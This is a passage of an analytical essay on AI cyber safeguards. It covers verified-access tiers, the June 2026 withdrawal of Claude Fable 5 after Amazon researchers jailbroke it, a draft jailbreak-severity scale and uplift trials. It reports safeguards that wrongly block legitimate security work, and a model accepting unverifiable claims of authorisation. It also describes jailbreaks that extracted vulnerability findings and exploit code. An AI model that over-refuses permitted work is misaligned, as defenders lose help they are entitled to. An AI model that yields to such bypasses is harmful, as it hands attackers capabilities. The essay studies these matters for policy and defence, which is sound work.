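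Some uses remain forbidden to everyone, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. This list is much shorter than Fable 5's prohibited category, which also includes developing malware and evading security software. A professional team that imitates real attackers may need to do both, and Red Team Access covers developing offensive tools. Verified users therefore appear to get access to the high-risk category and to part of what Anthropic forbids to the public.

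Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent, however well qualified the user is. This is compatible with Linder and colleagues' distrust of stated reasons. A stated malicious intent can reasonably count against a user even if an innocent explanation doesn't count in their favour, because honest users have little reason to pretend to be criminals.

### Judging the content or the person

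A rule about content needs no identity checks, but it treats an honest engineer and a thief alike if they send the same request. A rule about people can be used to distinguish between them, at least in principle, and the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions work in a similar way. By verifying users, an AI company learns some of what exporters usually know about their customers.

Under such a rule, better information is not necessarily more restricted. A certified tester may be given a polished exploit while a novice is refused a crude one. Users must provide more evidence to reach higher tiers because a better exploit could do more harm in the wrong hands, but whether the model answers no longer depends on quality alone.

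Identity is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. A thief could take over a verified account, or an employee could misuse one, so both companies set security conditions. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they run background checks, use phishing-resistant logins and control the devices their staff work on. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse.

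Verifying a user's identity does not show whose computer they are attacking. OpenAI says wider access requires more confidence about the user, the target system and whether the work is authorised. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic then has grounds to remove a customer who breaks this promise, but the promise is not a check on each target.

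The model may be a poor judge of authorisation. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.1 found that the model accepted claims of permission it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A user should not get an exploit merely by saying that a test is authorised, so account checks have to establish who is authorised, which the model cannot reliably do during a conversation.

Anthropic can also restrict what the system outputs. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Business customers can instead use Mythos through Claude Security, which scans their code and returns descriptions of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit.

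This lets a company learn about complex flaws without passing the checks for direct access to Mythos. But a description of an unknown flaw can also help an attacker, which is why the high-uplift rule exists. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the condition that customers scan only code they own.

### Objections and the companies' replies

Security workers complained early that the safeguards stopped legitimate work. In Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a user describes how Anthropic's coding tool blocked a request and how the company approved an application for dual-use work a few days later.

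The delay matters more during an intrusion than for planned work, because even Anthropic's current two-day target is then a long time to wait. Incident response is on Fable 5's benign list, so in theory nobody should need to apply for access to do it, but it is also sometimes blocked by mistake.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic replied that it had started cautiously and would loosen the safeguards over time, and the figures for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 show that it has done so. It also argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, written before Fable 5's release, had described making cyber safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge, and with Fable 5 the company put strength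 first.

A second complaint is that private companies now decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which a well-known security firm can demonstrate more easily than an unknown researcher. Some independent researchers find serious flaws for a living, but they cannot apply for the top tiers at either company.

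Verified users also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists in Anthropic's programme accepting closer monitoring in exchange for models without the usual filters. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns business customers that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now closely related. This loss of privacy could deter a researcher who works on government spyware, or a foreign company that would rather not describe its weaknesses to an American supplier.

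The companies have responded partly by widening access. OpenAI expects to admit more people as it gets better at checking identity and detecting misuse. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that offers free vulnerability scans to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The programme also sends engineers to help the operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. These measures help defenders who lack money or staff, but Anthropic still decides who receives the help. The company has called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, and for a transparent government process that gives defenders certainty about access.

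Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without using the developer's classifiers or proving who they are. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 withdrawal, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities at the centre of the dispute. SecurityBrief US reports that industry observers believe attackers already use comparable tools in private, in which case strict rules at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly inconvenience people who follow them.

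Anthropic's vulnerability rule partly accommodates this objection, because a finding no longer counts as high-uplift once other widely available models can make it. The drawback is that the least careful developer can change what counts as high-uplift. If one company released a very strong model with no safeguards, Anthropic's rule would immediately reclassify many findings as low-risk, even though the release had made the world more dangerous. Blocking those findings would then protect few people, which shows how little one company's restrictions can achieve alone.

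The companies' best answer is that a delay is still useful. Anthropic says it gave defenders early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws before similar models became common or reached attackers. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that the company expected such models to spread within six to 12 months. The value of the head start depends on how quickly people install fixes. One critic quoted by SecurityBrief US said that serious flaws found by the model took about two weeks to patch on average, while Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, had built working exploits for a disclosed flaw in under a day.

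## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over what it had revealed

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and obtained some information about software flaws. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much that mattered, largely because they compared it with different things.

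### From release to restoration

Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

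Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night.

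The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or take the model down. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying Anthropic had never refused a fix and had not received any details of the problem.

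On 26 June the department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

The Commerce Department sent its directive privately, and Just Security noted that the government had not published the order or the reason for it. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but did not explain which of those uses the models would enable.

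In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled "technology" if they contained information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. To use that argument, the government would have had to say which answers were dangerous. The letter instead required a licence for the models themselves, so it contained no judgement on the quality of what Amazon's researchers had found.

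### What the Amazon researchers obtained

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 identified some vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities the company had seen as few, minor and already known.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. The test therefore produced no zero-days. Compared with the catalogued flaws, the planted ones are better evidence of the model's ability because it could not have read about them during training.

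Moussouris describes the resulting code as scripts that test whether a patch works. This is compatible with Anthropic's description, since one way to test a patch is to try to trigger the flaw it is meant to fix. The same script would be a proof of concept if run against an unpatched copy. Defenders routinely write such scripts, but an attacker might also find one a useful starting point. Its usefulness to an attacker would depend on details that few people have seen. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

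Moussouris judged the findings to be ordinary defensive work and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She is well placed to judge, having helped negotiate the Wassenaar exemptions for defenders, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But she also publicly opposed the controls, and Anthropic chose to consult her. Other observers viewed the findings similarly, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* noted that the capabilities in the report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

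### Two baselines

Anthropic compared the findings with what other models could already do. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. These results imply that the jailbreak gave attackers almost no uplift, because the same help was available without a jailbreak.

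Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Its announcement omits how many attempts each model needed. A model that finds a flaw every time is much more useful than one that finds it once in fifty tries, though both "can" find it. The missing figures are unlikely to overturn the conclusion about an exploit that even Haiku 4.5 could demonstrate, but they could be decisive in a closer case.

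Officials were more concerned about the capabilities that the safeguards blocked. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Sacks said the jailbreak had defeated the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround had given access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

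If they were right, it hardly matters that the findings were unremarkable. Even if bypassing the model's safeguards produced only information that was widely available elsewhere, it would still be important to know whether the same method could have produced something more dangerous.

The main question is therefore whether the same technique could have drawn out abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of them, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. No published evidence supports the officials' stronger claim, and Moussouris's account of the report counts against it. But success on a few easy flaws does not show that a technique would fail on hard ones, and the government may have had evidence it did not release.

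S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the jailbreak gave access to everything.

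The findings may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access during their conversations about the jailbreak.

How much the fix matters depends on the choice of baseline. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which produced the same findings in Anthropic's own tests. For these findings, the fix may change which model helps the user more than what the user gets. It would be an obstacle only if the technique could also extract something from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 cannot provide, which is what the officials feared.

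Moussouris had argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests she was wrong about the fix, at least for this technique. But Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests, which supports her claim about defenders.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic argued that governments and developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks were serious. In early July it published a draft standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

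A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the grader asks | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Help that they can already get elsewhere | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
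| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | A technique that is public or very easy to find |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. They can raise it if the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that produced only that would score zero for breadth, so the sum could badly understate the danger. Graders can also raise the level if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others.

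*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, rates CJS-0 because it comes from widely available tutorials.

### How capability gain works

Capability gain, Anthropic's term for uplift, is the axis that deals most directly with the quality of information. The grader compares the jailbroken model's output with the tools and information attackers already have. These might include vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits, and fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Anthropic's first outline of the scale also included weaker AI models in the comparison.

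False positives lower the score. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 100 possible flaws in a program and only five are real. If an expert needs an hour to check each report, finding the five real flaws takes 100 hours, or 20 hours each. If 50 of the reports were real, each flaw would take two hours. A novice who cannot tell good reports from bad ones may get nothing from either list. Anthropic explains that with unreliable output, the attacker has to supply the judgement that the model was meant to replace.

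The size of the penalty should depend on how hard the output is to check. Failures set an attacker back much less on their own copy of a program than on a live network, as in NIST's contrast between private testing and monitored targets. The draft partly accounts for this by lowering the score when an attacker needs expertise to choose between outputs.

Help for experts scores higher than help for novices. The top score is for output that is at the level of a domain expert or significantly speeds up experts' work, if misuse would have severe consequences. Anthropic does not explain why, but a likely reason is that novices can learn from almost anything, including a textbook, whereas information that helps an expert is probably scarce. Experts are also better able to turn a partial answer into a serious attack.

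This is nearly the reverse of the company thresholds that focus on people of low to medium skill. It could lead graders to underrate a jailbreak that makes thousands of novices, like the participants in Che and colleagues' trial, slightly more competent. The other axes only partly make up for this. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using AI models rather than at hacking, so a jailbreak could be trivial to use and still produce material that only a security expert could understand. However, Mitchell reports that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task, so help to novices could still count.

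If capability gain is zero, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that produced useless information could get a high rating just because the information was easy to obtain. If all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, adding the scores would give a famous, effortless jailbreak that worked on every topic but produced only textbook material 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 out of 16.

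The rule also makes the rating depend heavily on the difference between zero and one. If a grader decided that the same jailbreak gave attackers a slight advantage, the total would be 13 and the rating could jump from the bottom of the scale to near the top. A secret, narrow and laborious jailbreak that gave experts an extraordinary advantage might score only 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. The grader could choose to raise its level, but the sum alone would rank it well below the jailbreak that gave only a slight advantage.

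On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon findings themselves would score zero for capability gain, and the assessment would end before the grader reached breadth, the axis closest to the officials' concern. A zero is therefore fair only if it covers everything the technique can unblock. The person who reports a jailbreak may have tried it only on easy tasks, so graders would need to try it on harder ones before deciding that it gives attackers nothing.

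### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, widely used software that records what a program does. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell at different times.

In the December 2021 versions, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak is therefore severe, because it gives an attacker a way into a great many systems whose owners do not know they are at risk. In the present-day version, the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is only CJS-0.

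The model's answer is equally accurate, specific and complete each time, and only its availability elsewhere has changed. On Anthropic's scale, then, the other qualities of information count only if it is scarce. CVSS 3.1, by contrast, slightly lowers a flaw's score if no exploit code is available.

A rating of zero means that blocking this answer would not protect anyone still running an unpatched copy of Log4j, since attackers can find the flaw without the model. Log4Shell is still dangerous to those users.

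The example is easier than most real cases because Anthropic specifies the baseline in advance, whereas in December 2021 nobody could have ruled out that a private tool could find the flaw. The present-day case is also simple, because Log4Shell is famous. A grader would have more trouble with a flaw that one rival model finds occasionally, or that an expert could work out from a recent patch.

### Who sets the baseline

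The draft describes the kinds of tools that belong in the baseline but does not name an independent body to choose them. A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own model can lower the severity score by choosing stronger models for comparison or giving them more attempts. The rule against lowering a provisional level does little to prevent this, because the choice of baseline affects the score before that rule applies.

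Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but object to developers grading themselves. They argue that companies have an incentive to understate severity because admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. They also argue that a finding one developer rates as top severity "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. They propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them against a common standard and notify every affected company. Until then, they want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

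Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has both experience of such disagreements and a stake in outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also credit Anthropic for its new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme doesn't pay researchers, but they don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

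Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's first outline, arguing that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility. It suggests moving the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, a project the writer discloses having helped to found.

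The article also objects that the four axes don't record where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can only produce text, but the same technique could do far more damage if the model controls a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber warns that organisations may rely on the published severity score instead of judging their own situation, as many did with CVSS.

An independent grader would still need a rule about which models belong in the baseline. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and somebody jailbreaks both. If each jailbroken model counts as a tool attackers already have, each company can cite the other's jailbreak to rate its own CJS-0. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 avoided this problem, because the company said in June that other models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass. The draft would be stronger if it required the baseline to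 include only what other models can do without a bypass.

Anthropic invited criticism from industry, academia and governments, but in late November its page still described the scale as an early draft.

### When every model improves

Even an honest grader could miss a general rise in what attackers can do. Suppose that in June a jailbroken model finds 60 of 100 difficult flaws and the best model available without a jailbreak finds 30, so the jailbreak adds 30. By December, new versions of both models each find 90. The jailbreak now adds nothing and its rating drops to CJS-0, although attackers can find three times as many flaws without a jailbreak as they could in June.

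This is the right answer for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because a developer that spent December blocking the technique would protect nobody and take staff away from other work. But Anthropic also wants the scale to help governments decide when to act. A government that looked only at these ratings could see repeated zeros while attacks became much easier.

More capable attackers do not necessarily cause more harm, because defenders get better tools too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an advanced capability may later become "commonplace defensive practice", as scanning for Log4Shell has. In the example, defenders could also use the unrestricted model to find the 90 flaws. Whether the danger rises would depend on how many they fixed before attackers exploited them, which a jailbreak rating does not measure. Measuring it would require a second assessment against a fixed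 set of targets and defences, repeated as the models improve.

The official who spoke to Axios described something closer to a fixed baseline: any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. A fixed baseline would capture a general rise in ability, but more and more models would cross it. By September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. If officials leave the baseline where it was in June, it will eventually cover ordinary products, including some that add little to what attackers can get elsewhere.

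## The RAND trial of AI help for less skilled attackers

Anthropic and the government argued about Fable 5 by comparing what different models could do, but neither published evidence of how much further a person would get with the model's help. Measuring that takes an uplift study with human participants. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised uplift study on cyberattacks, and Aguirre and colleagues reported the results in May 2026.

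### What the participants did

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains built as capture-the-flag challenges. The tasks involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND wanted to study attackers below expert level, so it recruited novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cyber security.

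Half of the participants had AI tools, and the other half formed control groups without them. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A follow-up paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), adds that participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. Participants therefore had to decide what to ask, carry out the steps and work out what had gone wrong, so even an excellent answer helped only those who could act on it.

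The control groups had no AI, so the measured uplift includes any help that a free or older model could also have given. Uplift measured against Google's baseline would include it too.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The gains in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant. A difference is usually considered significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

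Another weakness of the speed figures is that they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the finishers in each group may not be comparable. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up, they were probably among the slowest finishers, and their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

### Why an 18-point gain can fail to be significant

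RAND split its 157 participants into four groups by skill and AI access. If the groups were about the same size, each had about 39 people, and an 18-point gain among novices means about seven more of them finished. RAND's summary gives the gain but not the completion rates, so the rates in this table are invented. The last column shows the range of true gains reasonably compatible with each result.

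| People in each group | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 12 (31%) | 19 (49%) | 18 points | −3 to +39 points |
| 39 | 1 (3%) | 8 (21%) | 18 points | +4 to +32 points |
| 117 | 36 (31%) | 57 (49%) | 18 points | +6 to +30 points |

The width of the interval comes from the standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary by luck if researchers repeated the trial with new people:

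standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. In the first row, the standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69/39 + 0.49 × 0.51/39), or about 11 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 21 points, on either side of the gain. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. A few more able people landing in one group could account for all seven extra finishers.

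The second row has the same gain and the same number of people, but the gain is statistically significant. When hardly anyone finishes without AI, chance is less likely to produce a gap as large as eight finishers with AI against one without. The third row shows that tripling the size of the groups also makes the gain significant.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the true rates were those in the first row, a trial with 39 people per group would get a significant result a little over a third of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which would take about 115 people per group. Detecting a five-point gain, such as from 30% to 35%, with the same power would take nearly 1,400 per group. Trials of that size are rare. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 human uplift studies on various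 subjects and found a median of 110 participants per study.

The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. The two gains differ by 18 − 5 = 13 points. If each gain has a standard error of 11 points, the standard error of the difference is √(11² + 11²), or about 16 points, and the confidence interval runs from roughly −17 to +43. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call the evidence for higher uplift among novices "limited".

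The result still does not rule out uplift. An interval from −3 to +39 points would be compatible with AI having no effect or with it more than doubling the number of novices who finish. A developer that had to rule out uplift before release, as OpenAI sometimes does, would worry about the upper end of the interval, whereas one that withheld models only when uplift was proven could release the model.

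### Getting more out of a small group

Researchers can learn more from a small trial by counting partial progress. If a score records only whether someone finished, a person who got stuck on the last of six steps counts the same as one who never got past the first. Che and colleagues counted steps in their trial of AI-written code and found a significant gain with only 38 novices. But completing an extra step doesn't mean the attack succeeds, and the gain may not matter if the next step stops nearly everyone.

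Another way is to make the groups more alike before the trial begins. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI agent. Each participant then had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. Experts scored each confirmed security finding from one point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to eight, for taking over a system completely.

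Participants with AI made more valid findings, on more systems, and more of them got results inside the internal network, but the highest individual score came from someone working without AI. The AI group also attacked systems outside the permitted scope much more often, which would be a problem for a professional tester but would matter little to a criminal. When the researchers ran the same agent alone, it never gained a foothold on any internal machine, so the participants contributed something the agent lacked.

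These results look more impressive than RAND's, but better methods are only one possible reason. Participants had a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could run commands itself. Yu and colleagues also chose this set-up partly because safety refusals would seldom interrupt the work.

Meta took a third approach, testing each person both with and without AI. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining higher privileges.

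The non-experts completed 22% more phases with the model and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases, but neither change in phases was significant, and no non-expert completed every phase of either challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". The 22% is a relative increase, equivalent to going from 2.0 phases to 2.44, so it can't be compared directly with RAND's 18 percentage points. Meta's "novices" also had technical jobs, which probably puts them closer to RAND's technical tier.

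Comparing participants with themselves removes much of the variation that affected the RAND trial, because each person brings the same talent to both hours. But the hour with AI always came second, so participants could reuse what they had just learned. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this would exaggerate the model's benefit. They also mention influences that would understate it, such as sessions that ran late into scheduled meetings and participants who didn't like to interrupt the model while observers were waiting for its full output. If half of the participants had used the model first, the practice effect would mostly have cancelled out.

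### Onboarding and execution

RAND's most interesting finding about quality is that novices gained most from AI on the first questions in the chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance across all the tasks.

Help at the start can by itself produce the trial's overall pattern. Suppose 50% of novices get past the opening question without AI and 80% with it, and AI doesn't help after that. On an easy chain, where 60% of those who get past the opening question go on to finish, AI raises completion from 30% (0.5 × 0.6) to 48% (0.8 × 0.6). On a hard chain, where only 1% go on to finish, AI raises completion from 0.5% to 0.8%, so groups of about 40 would probably have no finishers with or without it.

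This matters because the grading schemes mostly give high grades to the opposite kind of information. An explanation of what a port scan is, or how to read an error message, would get a low grade for technical complexity from Linder and colleagues, and close to zero for capability gain on Anthropic's jailbreak scale. It is accurate but general, incomplete as an attack and available in textbooks. For a novice who would otherwise have given up in the first hour, it may still be worth more than a sophisticated exploit they cannot run. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can also answer the novice's exact question.

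Observations from a live hacking competition fit this account. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that some participants with little or no knowledge used AI to learn the missing concepts quickly and solve challenges they could not otherwise have approached. Others wrote poor prompts and kept asking until they got an answer they liked, which often led to failure. Che and colleagues report a related pattern among people who did tasks both with and without AI-written code. Those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, because if the researchers identified weak performers by their unassisted scores, some of them had scored unusually badly and would have improved anyway.

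RAND's evidence for onboarding is hard to interpret because participants who fail an early question have little chance to show what AI could do for them on later ones. Fewer people reach the later questions, so a gain there is harder to detect, and those who get that far without AI are likely to be the most capable members of the control group. AI may therefore have helped with execution more than the results suggest. The trial also cannot separate gains in skill from gains in motivation, and the two would call for different responses. If the developer later blocks the model, a novice who has learned something keeps that knowledge, whereas one who was only encouraged may not get much further.

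This finding makes safeguards harder to design. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to build advanced cyber capabilities. But new attackers need much the same help to get started as students and junior system administrators, and Anthropic's classifiers would treat most of that help as benign. Blocking it would seriously hinder honest beginners. The recommendation is easier to follow at later stages of an attack. RAND also advises researchers to focus their measurements on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly produce more successful attacks.

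### Competitions and self-selection

Much larger comparisons exist, but they come from competitions. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, a briefing from a company that sells cyber security training, reports on a three-day contest of 36 challenges in November 2025. In it, 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams were human-only. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%.

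The briefing also gives a more striking figure, a solve rate 3.2 times as high across all active teams. The company calculated this by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate for each challenge, then averaging the 36 ratios. This method gives hard challenges a lot of influence. If AI teams solved one challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams 20%, the ratio would be 2. If the rates on another were 2% and 0.25%, the ratio would be 8. The average ratio would be 5, even though the AI teams' combined solve rate would be only about twice as high.

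Whether the strongest teams gained most depends on the measure. Among the top 5% of teams, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrank from 3.2 to 1.69 times, while their advantage in speed grew from 1.4 to 4.1 times. The drop in the solve-rate advantage is partly a ceiling effect, since the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

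This seems to contradict RAND's trial, in which novices were faster with AI, but the company ranked teams by their contest results, which don't show how experienced the members were beforehand. A team may have reached the top 5% because its AI was good. The top group may also have been only six teams, which is 5% of the 120 AI teams. The speed figures again cover only solved challenges, so AI would look like a hindrance if it helped a weak team slowly solve a challenge it could never have solved alone.

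More seriously, teams apparently chose whether to compete with AI. Setting up an agent for a hacking contest takes some skill, so the teams that did it were probably better to begin with. At another of the company's events in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* remarks that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help.

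Differences in skill could in principle explain the entire gap. Suppose AI makes no difference, and strong teams solve 30% of challenges while weak teams solve 10%. If 85% of the AI teams are strong, they average 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 10 = 27%. If only 30% of the other teams are strong, they average 0.30 × 30 + 0.70 × 10 = 16%. Both averages match the contest's actual figures.

AI very likely helped many of the teams, but the contest cannot show how much. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading difference. Random assignment makes strong participants equally likely to end up in either group, and the confidence interval accounts for any imbalance left by chance. RAND's trial of 157 participants is therefore better evidence of AI's effect than the contest's 1,078 self-selected teams, even though RAND's estimate is very imprecise.

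### What the trial could not capture

Random assignment does not make the participants resemble criminals. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers who study malicious users have to rely on stand-ins, such as students and professionals, whose incentives are different. RAND's participants had all agreed to spend a day attempting attacks, so neither group included people who would consider it only after a chatbot made it look easy. The trial therefore could not measure how many new attackers AI would bring in, and onboarding help may do the most harm by bringing in such people.

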